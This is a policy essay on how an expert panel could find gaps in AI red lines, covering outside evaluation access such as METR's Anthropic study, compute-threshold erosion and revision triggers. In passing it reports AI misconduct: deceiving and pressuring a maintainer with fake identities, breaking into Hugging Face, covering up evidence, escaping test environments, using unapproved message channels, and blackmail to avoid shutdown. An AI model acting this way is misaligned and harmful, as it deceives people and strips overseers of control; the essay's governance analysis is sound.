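Suppose governments agreed on a red line against AI systems that develop their own successors without human control. A panel looking for gaps in it would need to know what the newest models can do, how much research they already do inside AI companies, whether they have acted without permission, and how developers are training the next ones.

| Evidence | Gap it could reveal | Who holds it |
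|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of released models | A dangerous ability that no list names | Anyone with access to the model, though often only the developer has a version without safeguards |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | The same, months earlier | The developer and any evaluators it admits |
| Internal use | A risk from a model that no customer can buy | The developer |
| Incidents | Behaviour that no rule describes | The developer, and sometimes the victim |
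| Training methods | A practice that makes models harder to control or check | The developer |

AI has no real equivalent of the air-monitoring stations that exposed the CFC-11 emissions. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite pictures and its power supply. From that they can work out roughly how much computing a company could be doing, but not what it is training or what the resulting model can do.

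### Why published research is not enough

Most outside researchers can study only released models. Outsiders knew about one unreleased model, "Model 2", because Anthropic chose to describe it in a risk report in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

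Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen people familiar with the matter said the gap between AI's power and human control of it is widening dangerously fast. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* that, according to some of the sources, the newest models at Anthropic and OpenAI had been difficult or even impossible to contain during internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use only, offer narrower products, or stop training stronger ones. Keeping them internal would leave the most capable models permanently out of reach of ordinary outside testing. The accounts are anonymous and give a panel little it could check for itself.

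Both international AI groups acknowledge that evidence is missing. The UN panel worries that the evidence will arrive too late. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 Safety Report that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

Published evidence can also mislead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with the Mythos model. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

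### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

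Anthropic gave METR internal figures on each main stage of training, computing power, and its unreleased models' benchmark scores, along with its forecasts for a future model. According to Mowshowitz, METR called this access unprecedented. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic also shared the date each model became available to most employees. With those dates, METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

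The access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

### What METR concluded

Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

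The published part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

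METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, that would mean Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described early signs of it doing so. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

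In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". It was less certain in the private version, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

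This is close to detecting a gap. A company had set a threshold for itself and reported publicly that it was still below a factor of two. Outsiders with access to the private figures found this less certain than it sounded. A panel with only the public report would have had no reason to question it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

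### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

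Anthropic said it was redacting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable argument, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the race between developers more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions served which purpose. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

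The redactions would be a serious problem for a panel trying to persuade governments. The published benchmark estimates include 1.1, which would mean the pace had hardly changed, and 2.9, which would mean it had nearly tripled. METR settled on a figure near two partly because of evidence that nobody else is allowed to see. A government that disliked this conclusion could cite the low end of the range, and the panel would have no public evidence to rule it out.

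### What outside review by permission can achieve

Reviewers who depend on a company's permission can still criticise it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. The criticism did not end the relationship in this case, and Anthropic gave METR wider access a few months later.

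Other developers have also let in outside reviewers. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could approve which non-public evidence was published. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this.

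The terms have improved since 2023, when METR tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude under agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings. But the developer still decides whether a review happens, when it starts and which questions it covers. This is why the dropped check on computing power matters. Governments could reasonably want to know whether a company's spending on safety matches its promises, and a reviewer who needs the company's permission could not insist on an answer.

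Cost is a much smaller obstacle. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every year at five developers would take about three full-time staff, which any large government could afford. Each study would cover only one question, but a public body with more staff could cover several. Without a right of entry, however, it would learn most about the companies most willing to be examined.

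### Evidence that does not need a developer's consent

Anyone can test a released model, and a model with downloadable weights can be tested without the developer knowing. Testing other models is subject to the developer's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that researchers who probe for dangerous behaviour risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, and asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. Test results are also weaker evidence when a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

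Government institutes can test some models before release. Bot Mutiny reports that in one test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. A list of banned capabilities might well have missed this behaviour, which combined deception and hacking against someone outside the test. The institute has worked with developers mainly through voluntary agreements, so early access still depends on their consent, although a company may hesitate to refuse a government. The institute also houses the Safety Report's secretariat, but this does not entitle the report's writers to see the institute's confidential results.

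An incident that affects somebody else can leave evidence that the developer does not control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face left traces on its systems, so OpenAI was not the only company with evidence of the break-in. METR later investigated the agents' behaviour, and its president gave written testimony to the US Senate. An incident that stays inside a laboratory leaves no such evidence with outsiders. According to METR, AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so even the developer may miss some incidents.

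California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public cannot demand to see these reports, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty for models with systemic risk. A panel could use such reports to look for patterns across companies that no single developer would notice.

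Insiders can tell a panel where to look. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that more senior employees are more concerned and that researchers still have no reliable way to align AI systems (Fortune, 2026). Warnings like this rarely contain enough detail to show that a particular rule has a gap. Fear of retaliation also keeps some people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents included a threat to take away shares that former employees had already earned if they criticised the company. California law now protects employees who work on serious risks and report them to the authorities, and the European AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025.

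The strongest way to find gaps without depending on developers' cooperation is a legal power to demand information. If a developer refuses to give the European Commission documents or access to a model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office showed in October that it is willing to ask about incidents inside companies when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.

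These powers may not reach every unreleased model. The AI Act's rules apply to models placed on the EU market, and its preamble excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product, but a developer could dispute this. California's law addresses internal use more directly by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could in principle allow a congressional committee to obtain METR's full report.

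Of the three AI panels, only the EU's can use such powers, through the Commission. The UN panel and the Safety Report depend on governments to share what they learn. Members who sit on more than one of these bodies cannot solve this, because they are not allowed to pass on secrets they learned through the EU panel.

### How developers could influence a panel

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics, and nine control of information. These counts reflect what the experts worry about, not how often companies succeed. An AI panel would be especially exposed to the last two, because many of its members would be academics who need access to models.

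Conditional access gives a company influence over an evaluator even if the company never makes a threat. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. The May review shows that METR is willing to take that risk, but outsiders cannot tell how many questions a more cautious evaluator decides not to ask. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

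An evaluator can depend financially on developers even if they pay it no fee. METR lists several developers that have given it access and free use of their models. But it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive losing one company's support, while a small university group might not.

Developer funding can also come with confidentiality terms. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known. People who relied on the benchmark had therefore lacked a fact they needed to judge it, though this did not prove that any score was wrong.

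Staff movement is hard to avoid in a small field. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work. METR also says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people with such ties. That may well be true, but auditing has far more qualified people to draw on. If a panel applied the same rules today, it might exclude many of the experts it needs.

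### Whether a panel without developers' staff would be ignorant

Companies could reply that people who have never trained an advanced model will not know what to look for. TEAP's halon committee gives this some support, since it relied on people who knew how users handled their equipment. Some knowledge of AI training is also unwritten, and a panel cannot request a measurement it does not know exists.

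METR's study suggests that access to a developer's data and researchers matters more than working for the developer. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff, who know the field well, had not expected a substantial acceleration before they saw Anthropic's data. They changed their view once they had the data and researchers to explain it, without joining the company.

Including insiders would not have settled the question either, because Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher said that AI let people try experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, far from METR's estimate for the company as a whole. A panel with one Anthropic employee might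 have heard only one of these views. METR, by contrast, interviewed about 15 people and compared their answers with the records.

A panel could therefore hear developers' staff as witnesses but exclude them from its decisions. Former employees could help it decide which records to request, provided they no longer hold shares in the company. Rival developers could check one another's technical claims, as competing chemical companies did. But where a new restriction would hurt every developer, the panel would need independent experts.

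### Evaluators inside laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

The arrangement began in October. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace but could still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two companies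 have had a commercial partnership since December 2025, so Accenture has some reason to keep the relationship friendly.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes a law requiring evaluators inside the leading laboratories, along with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. Whether this would protect a panel's evidence from capture depends on details that a legislature would have to settle:

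| Route to capture | Safeguard the law could include | Problem that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional access | A right to see records and interview staff, with a public list of refused requests | Evaluators may not know what to ask for |
| Funding | A fee on developers that a public body collects and spends | A government could cut the budget |
| Staff movement | Disclosure of job talks, and a waiting period before joining a company one has evaluated | Friendships, and fewer willing experts |
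| Confidentiality agreements | A full report for regulators, and an independent official to decide on public redactions | Some dangerous details must stay secret |

A legal right of access would answer Gyges's point about revocable authority, but only if developers could not choose or dismiss their evaluators, since a company could otherwise pick the least demanding one. Who controls redactions matters almost as much. An independent official could still remove details that would help rivals build stronger models, but would have no commercial reason to remove evidence that was merely embarrassing to the developer.

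Embedding evaluators in companies could worsen the problem of social ties. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Beim found that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, but it would sacrifice some of the knowledge they had built up.

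Evaluators inside a laboratory also could not simply pass everything to an international panel. The UN panel's members are spread across many countries, and some governments would like to see a leading developer's files. Even METR, which is much smaller, had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes no sensitive information was accessed.

A panel can often describe a gap without the secrets needed to prove it. For example, evaluators could tell it that AI agents at two companies had passed messages through unapproved channels, and that no existing rule covered this, without revealing how either company trained its agents. Regulators with access to the full evidence could confirm the account. The panel would still be relying on other people's judgement, but they would be people the developer could not dismiss.

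## How a panel could trigger revisions to AI red lines

A panel that found a gap would need a rule to revise. No international agreement contains a control list for AI. The nearest equivalents are the European Union's list of prohibited practices and the thresholds in several laws and bills for the computing power used to train a model.

### The rules that exist

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to review the list of prohibited practices once a year and report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The Commission must take the findings of relevant expert bodies into account, but it does not have to respond to them or propose a change. Changing the list requires new legislation, which usually takes Parliament and the Council more than a year to pass.

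The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is easier and quicker to change than its bans. The Commission can adjust it to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and the new figure takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

American bills often use a high training threshold too, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. California lawmakers have considered several ways to keep such definitions current. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year, with a board's approval, according to the California Legislature. An early draft of its successor, SB 53, let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis for the California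 Assembly. Under the version that became law in 2025, a state department only recommends new definitions each year, and the legislature has to make any change.

The California Legislature knew that the definitions in *California SB 53* (2025) could leave a gap. The bill includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would let a commission adjust a threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation.

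California has since shown how quickly an expert review can produce a proposal. In November 2026, about 14 months after SB 53 became law, a state agency that had consulted four outside experts recommended mandatory safety standards, a power to order emergency shutdowns, and a power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. These are still only recommendations. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments.

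### Proposals for international red lines

Scientists have been proposing international red lines for several years. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They also proposed red lines on gaining power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. At a later meeting in the same series, in Venice that September, participants proposed an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that governments adopted a minimum set of measures. These included registering models and setting tripwires, which are warning levels that call for a response.

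The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on red lines. Türk regards an AI as too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposed common safety standards, testing before release and incident reports within 72 hours, according to *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

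Türk's test is a general prohibition that would apply to models of any size, but inspectors would still need to know which models to test and what counts as an escape.

Developers have also suggested limits they could adopt themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each laboratory commit not to cross certain limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Because pretraining loss is measured before the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, a limit on loss alone could miss abilities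 that a model gains there.

### A hypothetical compute threshold

A hypothetical treaty rule covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its drafters chose this figure because, at the time, no smaller training run could produce the abilities they feared.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that capability (C) depends on the number of training operations (F) and the quality of the algorithms (b):

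C = k × ln F + b

The constant k measures how much extra computing helps. It averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Governments took 27 months to get from the Salisbury attack to a binding change in the chemical weapons schedules. If they took as long to revise the AI rule, the computing needed for the feared abilities would fall about 56-fold in the meantime:

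6^(27/12) = 6^2.25 ≈ 56

10²⁶ / 56 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴

By then a developer could produce those abilities with slightly less than 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the rule would not apply to any model trained with between that number and 10²⁶. Computing also gets cheaper, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much of it each year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of training a model with those abilities about 100-fold over 27 months.

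The result depends heavily on the delay and the rate:

| Delay before the rule changes | Fall at 3× a year | Fall at 6× a year | Fall at 9× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 12 months | 3-fold | 6-fold | 9-fold |
| 27 months | 12-fold | 56-fold | 140-fold |

The lowest rate in the table comes from the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government published in January 2025. The report projected a total efficiency gain of roughly 27-fold by the end of 2026. The highest rate is a second estimate by Ho and colleagues, who counted only the models with the most efficient algorithms at each point in time.

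The uncertainty is even greater than this table shows. The three Llama families gave very different results, and the full range was from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year. At 50-fold, the fall over 27 months would be more than 6,000-fold. The authors were suspicious of the family behind the highest figures but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that might save almost nothing in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If many techniques are like this, developers using less computing would benefit less, and the 56-fold figure would be too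 high. It would also be too high for developers who could not learn the leading laboratories' methods. But if AI is speeding up AI research, as METR's study suggests, past rates may be too low.

A rule with this threshold would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Kaplan disclosed in December that they took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that many of them used considerably less, even counting the second stage of training, and that some of them had advanced the frontier. One participant notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold.

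Whether this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If governments want to watch only the largest training projects, 10²⁶ may still identify them. If they want to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Drafters should state which purpose they intend, so that a panel can tell whether models below the threshold should have been covered.

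### What a panel would observe and report

The panel could start by giving models just below the line the same tests of dangerous abilities as the weakest models the rule was meant to cover. If a model below the line did as well as those models, the panel would have found a gap in the rule without estimating any trend. It would still need the training figures, which most developers do not publish, so a regulator would have to collect them.

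Trends would help the panel decide what to review and how soon to review it again. Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. In simulated data, it usually did so within two or three months. In real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in spring 2024, just below the doubling they counted as an acceleration.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three more things to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measurements would be more useful for a red line on AI that builds its own successors than for a compute threshold. Because the figures come from the company, a panel would need a legal right to check them.

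A useful finding would be short. In it, the panel would name the rule, describe the models or practices outside it, explain why they cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent, and state how sure it is. The panel would also draft a revision and estimate how many more developers it would cover. Governments have put off several ozone decisions by asking for more information, which is harder to do when they have specific wording in front of them.

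Lowering the threshold to 1.8 × 10²⁴ would be the simplest revision, but it would also cover older models that used as much computing less efficiently and are not dangerous. A better rule might use the lower number only to decide which models to test, and apply the heavy restrictions to those that fail.

Drafters could also allow for delay by setting a lower threshold at the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly says that the amount of computing inspectors watch has to grow over time or be large from the start. At sixfold yearly gains, a threshold ten times lower than necessary stays adequate for about 15 months. To allow for a 27-month procedure, it would have to start 56 times lower, and many harmless models would fall under the rule in the meantime. A faster trigger would let governments begin with a narrower rule.

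### Three strengths of trigger

A panel's finding could lead to a revision in three ways, which differ mainly in what happens if governments do nothing. The deadlines in the table are illustrative.

| | Who has to act | If nobody acts | Fall in computing needed before the first deadline, at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published warning | Nobody | The rule stays as it is | No deadline |
| Duty to answer within 90 days | Governments | The proposed wording goes to a vote at the next meeting | 1.6-fold |
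| Provisional change after 30 days | Governments, but only to keep the change | The change applies for six months, then lapses | 1.2-fold |

A panel can publish a warning quickly and without a new law, although a warning is advice and not strictly a trigger. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face breach about two months after the incident. It released an advance unedited version so that the brief would be out while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The brief found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, but no government was required to respond.

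A duty to answer would require governments to adopt the panel's wording, adopt something different, or refuse and give reasons. They could still refuse every time, as the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can with WHO's recommendations. The treaty should also set a consequence for not answering. An automatic vote would be a modest one. If adopted revisions needed ratification, most of the time saved would be lost, so the treaty would also need an opt-out procedure.

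Under the strongest trigger, the panel's finding would temporarily change the rule. Drug law has precedents for temporary controls, though political bodies or officials, not scientists, impose them. The 1961 drug convention lets the Commission on Narcotic Drugs order provisional controls while it considers a listing, and American officials can control a new drug for two years, with a possible one-year extension, while they complete the normal procedure. For AI, a provisional change should carry only light duties, such as registering a model, testing it and protecting it from theft. A company could comply without withdrawing a product, and would lose little if governments later let the change lapse.

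Temporary rules also suit the problem that Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's law. AI changes so quickly that acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. A rule that expires is less likely to become entrenched, and the tests developers run while it is in force would give governments better evidence for deciding whether to keep it.

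### Whether a trigger would make the panel a target

A panel that could change the law, even for six months, would attract pressure that an advisory panel avoids. Governments would fight harder over who sat on it, and developers would have more reason to influence its members. The methyl bromide committee reversed a recommendation in 2004 while the United States was hinting that it might leave the ozone treaty.

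Having no power does not protect a panel, though. The United States objected to the UN panel's members before they had published anything. The incentive to capture a panel also differs among the three triggers. If governments only have a duty to answer the panel, a hostile government can vote no, which is easier than capturing the panel. If the panel's finding takes effect provisionally, before any vote, there is more to gain from influencing the panel.

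The best protection is to reduce the panel's discretion. Governments could agree in advance that a finding requires two testing teams, using different methods, to show that a model the rule doesn't cover performs as well as the weakest model it does cover. Lobbyists would then have to dispute the results of tests that other scientists could repeat. They would still lobby over the test when governments first wrote it, as they did over the loose exemption for methyl bromide, but that argument would take place in public and mostly once. Long, staggered terms for panel members and a budget fixed for several years would also make it harder to punish the panel for a finding.

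### Whether governments would give up control

California's experience supports the sceptics. Its legislature considered letting officials update a definition but kept the decision for itself. Countries are likely to be more protective of a technology they see as vital to their economies and armed forces.

But governments have accepted faster procedures before. The European Commission's 2003 study looked at 13 members of the ozone treaty, including the United States, China and India. Each had also joined several environmental treaties with an opt-out procedure and had almost never objected to a change. Still, governments give up far less by adding a bird to a protected list than by restricting a leading industry.

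If governments had a duty to answer the panel, they would still make every decision, but they could no longer avoid deciding. A provisional change goes further, and many governments would accept it only with an opt-out, at least at first. Even then, a government would have to object openly to avoid the change.

Opt-outs would be a serious weakness if they came from the few countries that develop most advanced AI. A threshold that did not apply in the United States or China would miss most of the models it was meant to cover, and no trigger can fix this. A smaller group of willing governments could still apply the rule to models sold in their markets, as the EU does, but that would not cover models a company uses only internally.

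### Whether publishing a gap would help people use it

A panel that announces a gap in a rule tells everyone where the rule does not apply. If it reported that 2 × 10²⁴ operations were enough to produce a dangerous model, a developer could avoid the rule by planning a training run just below its 10²⁶ threshold. Announcing a gap is more dangerous when the rule bans particular abilities, because an exact description of what the ban omits might help somebody build a weapon.

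Developers would learn little from a warning about compute thresholds because they already know how much computing they use, but governments would learn much more. For example, the backslashN discussion describes a plan, called Plan A, under which developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computer cluster large enough to exploit them. Kaplan's figures suggest that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough, if they are not already, which anyone relying on the plan would need to know.

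When a gap is dangerous to describe publicly, the panel could borrow a practice from computer security. Researchers who find a software flaw often tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The panel could likewise give governments a confidential report and publish only the general category of the gap. Once governments had closed the gap, the panel could publish a fuller description, permanently leaving out the most hazardous details. The risk of leaks would grow with the number of governments that received the report.

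This objection is strongest against a published warning, which reveals the gap without closing it. It is weakest against a provisional change, which can take effect on the day the panel publishes.

### False alarms

The acceleration test by Ho and colleagues gave false alarms 38% of the time on average when run on simulated data with no acceleration. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period the test covered. Suppose a panel ran the test 1,000 times, progress had accelerated in 100 of those cases, and the test caught them all. It would also raise about 342 false alarms (38% of 900), so only 23% of its alarms would be right. If the panel also required a positive result from a second, unrelated test with the same error rate, this would rise to about 43%.

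Governments would soon stop listening to a panel that was wrong three times out of four. Ho and colleagues recommend using their test to flag possible accelerations for further investigation and combining it with other evidence. The panel should respond to a flag by testing models, and trigger a revision only on the basis of those test results.

A stronger trigger should also require stronger evidence. A mistaken warning mostly hurts the panel's credibility, and a mistaken demand for an answer also takes up a few government meetings. A mistaken provisional change costs companies money. Still, light duties can be worthwhile when the evidence is far from certain. If a finding had a 23% chance of being right, imposing them would make sense as long as unnecessary duties did less than about 30% as much harm as a missed gap (0.23/0.77). That would often be true of registration and testing, but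 rarely of a ban on a successful product.

If provisional changes can lapse, the panel can also be wrong without causing a lasting dispute. The panel should publish how many of its findings governments confirmed, rejected or ignored, and how many later proved correct. A panel that never raised a false alarm would probably be waiting too long. The OPCW's board was right to be cautious about the Novichoks in 2011, but as a result governments had nothing to decide.

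### Who should hold the trigger

Of the three triggers, a duty to answer is the best general choice for an international agreement. It would have forced a public decision on n-propyl bromide, and it leaves governments in control. The agreement should limit provisional changes to numerical thresholds and the duty to test, where delay does the most damage and a mistake is easiest to undo. A group of scientists should not impose new bans on uses of AI, even for six months, because such bans involve political judgements about rights and benefits.

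The International AI Safety Report is a reasonable candidate for the role. It already tracks the relevant trends, about 30 countries support it, and its Key Updates can come out between editions. A new body would take time to set up and would compete for the same few experts.

The Safety Report would nevertheless be poorly suited to this role. It is not allowed to recommend policies. Its chair has the final say over its contents, so one person's judgement could start a legal process in dozens of countries. Governments and companies that now comment on a draft would start negotiating over it like a treaty, and its writers might then soften an uncertain finding that readers needed to know about. No third edition has been announced, so there is also no guarantee that a test could be repeated for a new edition next year.

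The UN panel can publish a warning whenever it chooses, but its mandate is non-prescriptive, and the General Assembly could narrow that mandate in 2027.

The agreement that contains the red lines should give a separate committee the power to trigger revisions. The committee could have perhaps 20 or 30 members, none of them current employees or shareholders of AI developers. The Safety Report and the UN panel would supply evidence. If either described a possible gap, the committee would have to open a review within a month, and it could also open one on its own initiative. After each review, it would publish a finding that met the agreed test or explain why it had not made one.

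The EU could try this without waiting for a treaty. Its scientific panel can already make the AI Office decide whether to act on a model. Legislators could extend that power to the list of prohibited practices by requiring the Commission to respond, in its yearly review, to any gap that a majority of the panel reports. For the compute threshold, they could go further and require the Commission to either propose a new figure within 90 days of such a finding or publish its reasons for keeping the old one. Parliament and the Council would keep their right to object.
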